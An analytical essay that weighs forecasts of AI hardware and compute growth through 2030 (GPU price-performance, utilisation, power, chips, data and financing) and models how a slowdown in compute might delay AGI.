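Prices also depend on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times as much. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI counts what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturers, while NVIDIA's prices include a gross margin of about 75%. Competition could therefore make computing much cheaper even if chips stopped improving.

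It is too early to judge the forecast that rack-level gains will run out by 2027. As Dettmers expected, the step from the GB300 to Rubin brings a much smaller gain than the previous step for agents with long cached conversations, but it still more than doubles the number of these agents that one GPU can serve.

### Is idle arithmetic slack?

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a program achieves, and the peak depends on precision. Together AI does not specify which peak Fu's 20% refers to, but based on DeepSeek's published figures, Fu probably means the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million H800-hours. At six FLOPs per active parameter per token, the run took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. That is 17% of what the chips could have done in that time at their 8-bit peak, or 35% at their 16-bit peak.

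The room for improvement seems larger when performance is compared with the 8-bit peak than with the 16-bit peak. Asterisk reported in 2023 that training runs achieved 30–75% of peak at best, and about 60% on NVIDIA's A100. If V3's training had reached 60% of the 16-bit peak, it would have cut GPU-hours by a factor of 1.7. Reaching 60% of the 8-bit peak would have cut them by a factor of 3.5, but some of the calculations need higher precision than 8-bit.

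Fu's figure for inference also agrees with DeepSeek's data. In early 2025, each DeepSeek decode server generated 14,800 tokens per second at about 74 billion FLOPs per token, which is 7% of the server's peak 8-bit throughput. The prefill servers reached about 15%, counting only uncached tokens and excluding attention.

However, memory bandwidth limits decode, so a server can be fully occupied while most of its arithmetic units sit idle. When Llama 3 8B reaches its bandwidth ceiling on one H100 with 32 users and short conversations, it uses only 5% of the chip's 16-bit arithmetic capacity, and perfect software could not raise that share. Erdil's model of inference speed combines limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency. Improving a resource that isn't the bottleneck doesn't make inference faster.

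The gap between the speed of real systems and their hardware limit is a better measure of the room for improvement. Epoch AI estimated from benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5 that GPUs achieved only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. Erdil assumes that an H100 can sustain 75%, so better software might make decode up to 2.5 times faster. TileRT nearly doubled the speed for a single user on the same eight GPUs, which is direct evidence that some of this gain is available.

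Operators can also use idle arithmetic capacity to reduce the number of memory reads. Speculative decoding does this and tripled the speed of Kimi K3 for a single user. Together AI is working on a speculative decoding system called Atlas. Serving software can also process new prompts while other users' answers wait on memory. Fu is therefore right that spare arithmetic capacity has value, although operators could recover far less than the 93% that DeepSeek's decode servers left unused.

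Agents' long conversations also strain HBM capacity, according to SemiAnalysis, and faster arithmetic does not help a server that has run out of memory.

Fu's own earlier work illustrates how software gains can shrink in large training runs. He co-developed FlashAttention, a way of computing attention with fewer memory reads and writes, which tripled training speed on GPT-2. According to Asterisk, attention accounts for only about 20% of the cost of most large training runs, so even eliminating that cost would make them only about 1.25 times faster.

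Higher utilisation is also a one-time gain. Going from 20% to 100% would multiply useful arithmetic by five, which equals about four years of growth at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year. Fu's argument is a good answer to the claim that computing has already reached its limit, but it doesn't show that hardware will keep improving once that gain is used up.

### One or two years of scaling

Dettmers bases his deadline on a change in costs. He says companies used to get linear gains for roughly linear spending because GPUs improved exponentially, and that they now have to pay exponentially more. But training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Chips gave about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, so spending on training had to grow more than threefold a year. Costs were therefore already growing exponentially while models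 improved. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. That growth must end at some point, but it could end because money or electricity runs short while GPUs continue to improve.

An earlier forecast of this kind failed. In 2023 Asterisk calculated that if memory bandwidth limited training, compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030, a scenario it compared to "getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs the same year, roughly 24 times the estimate for GPT-4. Asterisk had warned that faster memory and better algorithms could change the outcome.

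The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, shows no plateau after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, though Dettmers had suggested that Gemini might signal one. Gemini 3 Pro came out three weeks before his essay and scored 154. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The 12-point gain in under ten months is about 15 points a year, the same pace that Epoch AI found after progress sped up in April 2024.

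By mid-November, two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, topped the index. But Epoch AI had changed its statistical method on 4 November, so new scores may not be comparable with September's. Globaia, a site that displays Epoch AI's data, shows a top score of 174. It also puts GPT-4 at 122, about four points below its earlier score, which suggests that the whole scale has shifted. The rise from 166 to 174 is therefore not a reliable measure of recent progress.

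These results do not refute Dettmers's forecast, because he allowed for one or two more years of scaling, which would end in December 2026 or December 2027. The steady rise also fits his rule about linear progress, since the score went up by a constant amount each year while spending multiplied. But progress looks exponential on a different measure. METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and Globaia estimates that this length doubles every four months.

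The sales data support Fu's point about lagging models. By Epoch AI's figures, Blackwell GPUs accounted for 6% of spending on AI chips in 2024 and 66% in 2025. The models that Dettmers found unimpressive in 2025 were therefore trained mostly on older hardware. However, if the new clusters had brought a sudden jump in ability, the index should have risen faster in 2026 than before, and by September it had not.

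*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, through better algorithms, cheaper hardware and competition. A hardware gain of 1.5 times a year explains about a fifth of that fall on a logarithmic scale. If GPUs stopped improving and everything else continued, the price would still fall three- to sevenfold a year. The paper also supports Dettmers's view of costs at the frontier. Running the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, and progress on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was about half as fast at a fixed cost.

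A fair test in 2027 depends on the new hardware arriving, which it probably will. SemiAnalysis considers the American data-centre construction planned for that year largely locked in, with 2028 less certain. If the index keeps rising at its current pace, the best model at the end of 2027 should score about 185 on September's scale. At half that pace, it would score about 176. A shortfall of two or three points would mean little, because the uncertainty range for a single model is around seven points wide, but a shortfall of nine would support Dettmers.

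A slowdown in capability would confirm Dettmers's explanation only if performance per dollar also stalled across the chips sold in 2026 and 2027, and Rubin racks served real workloads at nearly the same cost as GB300 racks. If models kept improving while chips stalled, he would be right about GPUs but wrong about scaling. Fu's case would be strongest if models trained on the new clusters pulled ahead of the trend and developers reported much higher utilisation.

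### What depends on the definition of AGI

Dettmers counts an AI as AGI only if it can do everything people do, including physical work. He criticises people in the Bay Area for leaving physical tasks out of their definitions and for ignoring how many resources a system uses. He doubts that robots will do physical work, for reasons that have little to do with GPUs. He expects physical-world data to remain too expensive to collect, and he says specialised machines already run factories better than general robots could. He thinks the remaining tasks, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts or unloading a dishwasher, are mostly not worth automating.

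By this definition, AGI could fail to arrive even if chips improved at their present rate for decades. But if the remaining physical tasks matter so little to the economy, a system that could do everything else would still transform it, even if it did not count as AGI. His examples also leave out nursing, construction and repair work, which are hard to automate and economically important.

If AGI means only work that people can do at a computer, Dettmers's argument about robots no longer applies, and he has to rely on his claims about hardware and scaling. The evidence on price-performance contradicts the most important of those claims. But current models still fall short of even this easier definition. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two in its index, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. Those models were still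 improving, so the result shows how far AI had to go but not that hardware had stopped its progress.

Dettmers's argument against superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, depends more directly on hardware. He says that a self-improving AI would meet the same diminishing returns as human engineers, and that it could not speed up the development, manufacture and testing of HBM. New memory plants do take three to five years to build, and much of that time goes to construction, which better reasoning cannot eliminate. He also says that AI could add little to inference software because engineers have largely solved the problem. AMD's work on DeepSeek V4-Pro is a counterexample. In the months after the model's release, AMD's engineers made the company's chips run it more than 100 times faster, and Fu reports that agents can already help write the kind of kernels that produced this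 speedup.

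## Compute growth to 2030: would a slowdown delay AGI?

Dettmers bases his deadline on chips that stop improving. But the compute used to train and run frontier models could stop growing even while chips improve, if developers run short of money, electricity or chips. To keep training compute growing fivefold a year, developers have had to more than triple their spending annually. They cannot do that forever, and forecasters disagree about when compute growth will slow and how much that would delay AGI.

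### Epoch AI's forecast of 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The report looked at four constraints and estimated the largest run that each would allow:

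| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run, FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not a question of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

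An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches one H100's peak speed. The latency limit arises because a model trains on one batch of text after another, and each batch takes a minimum time to pass through the layers and back. Larger batches spread that time over more tokens, but beyond a certain size the model learns little extra from them.

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 GW. Epoch AI estimated that the best-supplied American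 company could gather about 8 GW by then.

This was a forecast of what would be technically possible. Epoch AI thought that whether it happened would depend on companies being willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Where the limits stand in late 2026

The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in 2025. The 2030 run would be 400 times larger. Developers would reach that size in late 2029 if compute grew fourfold a year, and just before the end of 2030 if it grew threefold. Few developers still disclose their compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trend has held since. Nesov's estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs for 2026 models would put them slightly behind fourfold growth.

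Data centres are easier to track, because they show up in satellite images and building permits. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI expected in June to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. The capacity of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, although errors in the data could put the true rate anywhere between 2.3 and 5.1. Epoch AI doesn't expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027, when a Google site would reach 2 million. Meta's Hyperion would reach 3.7 million in January 2028, which would bring the largest site's capacity back to its trend.

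A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs lasting nine months needs about 21 million H100-equivalents, if they sustain 40% of their 16-bit peak speed. That is roughly the world's stock in May 2026. If the largest site's capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach that level around the start of 2029. At 2.3-fold a year it would take until early 2030, leaving just enough time to finish the run that year.

Power looks less scarce than it did in 2024. In the spring of 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held the record for power at a single site, with about 1.1 GW. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that record doubles every ten months, which would take it to 6 GW in 2028. Companies can also train a model across several sites. You cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, though they need much of it to serve customers.

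Chip supply is also enough for the 2030 target if it keeps growing. If one developer held a fifth of the world's computing power and put half of that into a single run, the world would need about 210 million H100-equivalents, 13 times You's estimate of what was operating at the end of 2025. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that would take until autumn 2028. Epoch AI gives that rate for new capacity since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, and the 2028 date depends on HBM makers keeping up. Growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before.

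Data may be scarcer than the 2024 report allowed for. In *Slowdown After 2028* (spring 2025), Nesov points out that mixture-of-experts models need more training text than dense ones for the same compute. He expects very sparse models to need 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs needs 400 trillion tokens, which is Epoch AI's low estimate of all the data available in 2030. Epoch AI had calculated that the same data would support a run 15 times larger.

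The datasets that developers had disclosed by then were about a tenth of that size, at 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. In a 2023 experiment that Nesov cites, training on the same text up to about five times was nearly as good as using new text, and up to 15 times still helped somewhat. A commenter on his post doubts that this carries over to trillions of tokens, because the largest datasets already explain the same ideas many times in different words. If text runs short, developers can put compute into video or reinforcement learning instead.

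The latency limit is still far off. Its low end is 15 times the size of the 2030 run.

Money has become the most visible constraint. Worldwide capital spending on AI is estimated to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of global output (You). In the United States, AI data centres and their equipment made up about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That raised the share for all computing infrastructure to about 1.5%, from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at that pace.

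### The case for a slowdown after 2028

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, with a combined speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to reach 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2026, about 160 times as much, a trend of 3.55-fold growth a year. According to Epoch AI's June data, Abilene would reach about that size in November.

A training system with 100,000 H100s cost $4–5 billion in 2024. The Abilene system would cost $22–28 billion, so the price of a frontier system was rising 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, one would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov calls $140 billion borderline plausible and doubts anyone will pay $770 billion unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

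Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov estimates improves 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase at 1.4-fold a year would take 22 years, until about 2050.

Commenters on the post disputed how severe the slowdown would be. One expected NVIDIA's profit margins to shrink when customers stop competing for chips. Nesov replied that removing the margins entirely would save at most 2.8 of the 22 years. Another commenter estimated growth from the supply side, with factories making 1.3 times as much chip area each year and each square millimetre computing 1.2 times as fast. Compute would then grow 1.56-fold a year and the same 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22, though either rate is far below today's.

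You reaches a similar conclusion by looking at who owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its output, and together they had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and their compute kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow no faster than the total, so keeping up fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. You considers this feasible only if AI is already accelerating the whole economy.

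Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects a slowdown for a different reason. He argues that each additional unit of compute now improves models less. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he finds from OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Developers could make increases of that size at first because they began with very little reinforcement learning. Once it takes up a large part of training compute, another such increase would multiply the total by thousands. Most further gains would then have to come from models that write longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive.

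Toby Ord says in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* that his predictions are "more about appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He also expects benchmarks to hide part of the slowdown, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that software can check, and benchmarks consist largely of such tasks.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* says that more inference is often cheaper than more reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve, but adds that reinforcement learning also teaches models tasks they could not do at any inference budget. It says that the data on scaling are limited and that developers have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since the models Ord studied. Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index had not slowed by September 2026, but Ord had predicted a slowdown only from 2027.

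### The case against

Investors are already financing part of the 2028 build-out. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how Anthropic, with less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced its plans in November 2025, came to use nearly $50 billion of other people's money:

- **Chips.** Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying.
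- **Buildings.** Developers of five data centres borrowed $15.2 billion. They will lease the buildings to the cloud company Fluidstack, which will serve Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the rent if Fluidstack defaults.

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 GW in this way through 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. NVIDIA's chief executive puts the cost at up to $50 billion per gigawatt. At that upper figure, 20 GW would cost $1 trillion, enough for several of Nesov's $140 billion systems.

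Lenders in these deals also charged more for debt without a guarantor. The rate was 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not back, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest, although the unbacked lenders are also repaid last. Broadcom and Google both profit from selling TPUs, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt the guarantors at the same time as the borrowers. Epoch AI concludes only that money is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. The Information, introducing a panel of cloud computing executives, described capital as the main bottleneck and put the investment needed by 2030 at nearly $7 trillion.

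A halt in spending growth would not immediately halt compute growth either. Chips last for years, so a company that spends the same amount every year still adds to its stock. You therefore expects no "wall" in 2029. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still considers it likely that current trends will continue to 2030. It names investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons they might not.

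Better algorithms could make up for some of the missing hardware. Researchers multiply the compute used by an efficiency factor to get effective compute, the amount that an older method would have needed for the same result. Estimates of how fast this factor grows vary widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. Nesov cites a like-for-like comparison in which six years of changes to the transformer reduced the compute needed only fivefold, or 1.3-fold a year. That comparison leaves out mixtures of experts and improvements made after pretraining. He also argues that some gains don't accumulate, because a trick that helps this year's models may not help models that are much larger.

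The choice of estimate matters most once spending levels off. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year through better chips alone, effective compute would double each year on Nesov's figure and grow about fivefold on the central estimate of Whitfill and colleagues. All these calculations assume that algorithmic progress continues at the same pace when compute slows, an assumption Whitfill and colleagues dispute.

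### From compute to a date

Whitfill and colleagues forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes half the time. Their model has two parts. First, the time horizon depends on effective training compute:

time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

Second, algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, and ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. With a constant amount of compute for experiments, the percentage improvement would therefore shrink every year. For efficiency to keep growing at a steady rate, experimental compute has to grow too:

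growth of efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth rates are logarithmic, so going from 4-fold to 2-fold a year halves the rate. If developers divide their compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, the two parts combine into one rule:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

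The factor γ measures how much the time horizon grows when only training compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it at 0.454 from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. An earlier estimate of λ ÷ β is about 0.95. Together these give a combined exponent of 0.89, so fourfold growth in compute a year doubles the time horizon about every seven months, the rate METR measured for 2019–2025. With spending flat and chips improving 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time would be about two years.

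The study projected compute from OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, as the press reported it in 2025, and assumed that growth stays at its 2029–2030 rate after that. In this projection, compute follows its past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | about 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
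| One-month tasks, 80% success | about 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | about 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The last row uses a version of the model in which each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time horizon by less than the one before. That version fits the data slightly better, but two model families are not enough to establish which version is right. Whitfill and colleagues also tested a model in which human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress. In that model, halving compute growth cut time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

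In the model, a slowdown in compute affects AI systems at once. In practice, developers need time to learn to use new hardware, so progress lags it. A commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if compute slowed greatly by 2029, progress would become obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032.

AI systems have also improved faster since the study came out, if Globaia's four-month doubling time is right. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR extrapolated from OpenAI's o1, a December 2024 model with a 39-minute horizon. Reaching one-month tasks required eight more doublings, which would take until autumn 2029 at the old pace but only until August 2027 at four months per doubling. That is before the slowdown begins in any of these forecasts, so the slowdown would cause no delay.

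The faster pace is also hard to reconcile with the model. Time horizons that double every four months grow eightfold a year, which under the model's rule would require compute to grow about tenfold a year. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold. Algorithms may have improved faster, or developers may be spending more on inference for each task, as Ord expects. In either case, the link between compute and time horizon is looser than in the model. The new trend is also less certain than the old one because it covers a shorter period and longer tasks are harder to measure.

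The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a model in December 2025 that also converts compute into dates. Unlike the main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, it allows research labour, including work done by AI systems, to speed up algorithmic progress. A slowdown in compute therefore matters less if AI has already taken over much of the programming. The group's earlier compute forecasts were high. AI 2027's compute forecast projected a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOPs by late 2026. At the same assumed 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 would need about nine months to do that much computation.

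### A worked example

If AGI needs a fixed amount of effective compute, 1,000 times today's level, tenfold annual growth would reach it in three years. At fourfold growth, each factor of ten takes 1 ÷ log₁₀ 4 = 1.66 years, so reaching the same amount would take about five years. AGI would be delayed by about two years, or eight months for every factor of ten that remains when the slowdown starts.

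Whether algorithmic progress also slows makes a larger difference. Tenfold annual growth could combine fourfold growth in physical compute with 2.5-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. If growth in physical compute slows to 1.6-fold but algorithmic progress does not slow, the total is fourfold. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, its gain drops to about 1.4-fold and the total to 2.2-fold, so each factor of ten takes almost three years. The last two columns assume the slowdown starts after two years, in late 2028.

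| Target, compared with today | No slowdown | Fourfold growth from now | Slowdown after two years, algorithms unaffected | Slowdown after two years, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2 years | 3.3 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 3 years | 5.0 years | 3.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 10,000 times | 4 years | 6.6 years | 5.3 years | 7.9 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 6 years | 10.0 years | 8.6 years | 13.8 years |

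A slowdown in 2028 doesn't delay a target that developers would have reached by then. For a distant target, the delay can range from under three years to nearly eight, depending on whether algorithmic progress needs a growing supply of hardware.

### Research automation

Whitfill and colleagues state that their main model rules out a software-only singularity, a runaway in which AI systems keep improving their own software without more hardware. It does so by assuming that experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress. If AI systems could replace researchers, and researchers were in short supply, progress could speed up even as compute growth slowed. In the worked example, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 6.25-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold to cancel the slowdown completely, which is twice the rate on a logarithmic scale.

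Their version with human researchers roughly shows how much automation that would take. In it, labour accounts for about two-thirds of the research input, and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, research labour would have to grow about twelvefold a year to keep the time horizon on its old path. No company can hire people that fast, but copies of an AI researcher might multiply at that rate if the cost of a given benchmark score keeps falling 13-fold a year.

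This calculation favours automation because the formula lets labour replace experiments without limit. In practice, a million AI researchers sharing one cluster could not test most of their ideas. In the main version of the model, extra researchers achieve nothing. The truth presumably lies between the two, but no experiment has yet shown where. In its paper, METR expects limits on compute to slow the growth of the time horizon somewhat, partly offset by more investment in algorithms. It also considers substantial automation of AI research likely once the horizon reaches tens of hours.

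### A threshold nobody can locate

The worked example assumes that AGI requires a known amount of effective compute, but no one knows that amount. Estimates based on the brain don't supply it, because they cover the compute needed to run a system, not to train one. Training could take about as much compute as developers already use, or far more than they could build this century. AGI might also depend more on an idea no one has had yet than on any amount of compute.

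The amount of compute needed for AGI is unknown, so a slowdown changes the odds of reaching it in each year. Suppose each further factor of ten in effective compute adds 10 percentage points to the chance of AGI. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for five years, the chance of reaching AGI would be 50%. If growth fell to fourfold a year after two years, the five-year chance would be 38%, or 30% if algorithmic progress slowed as well. In all three cases, 20 percentage points come from the first two years, before any slowdown.
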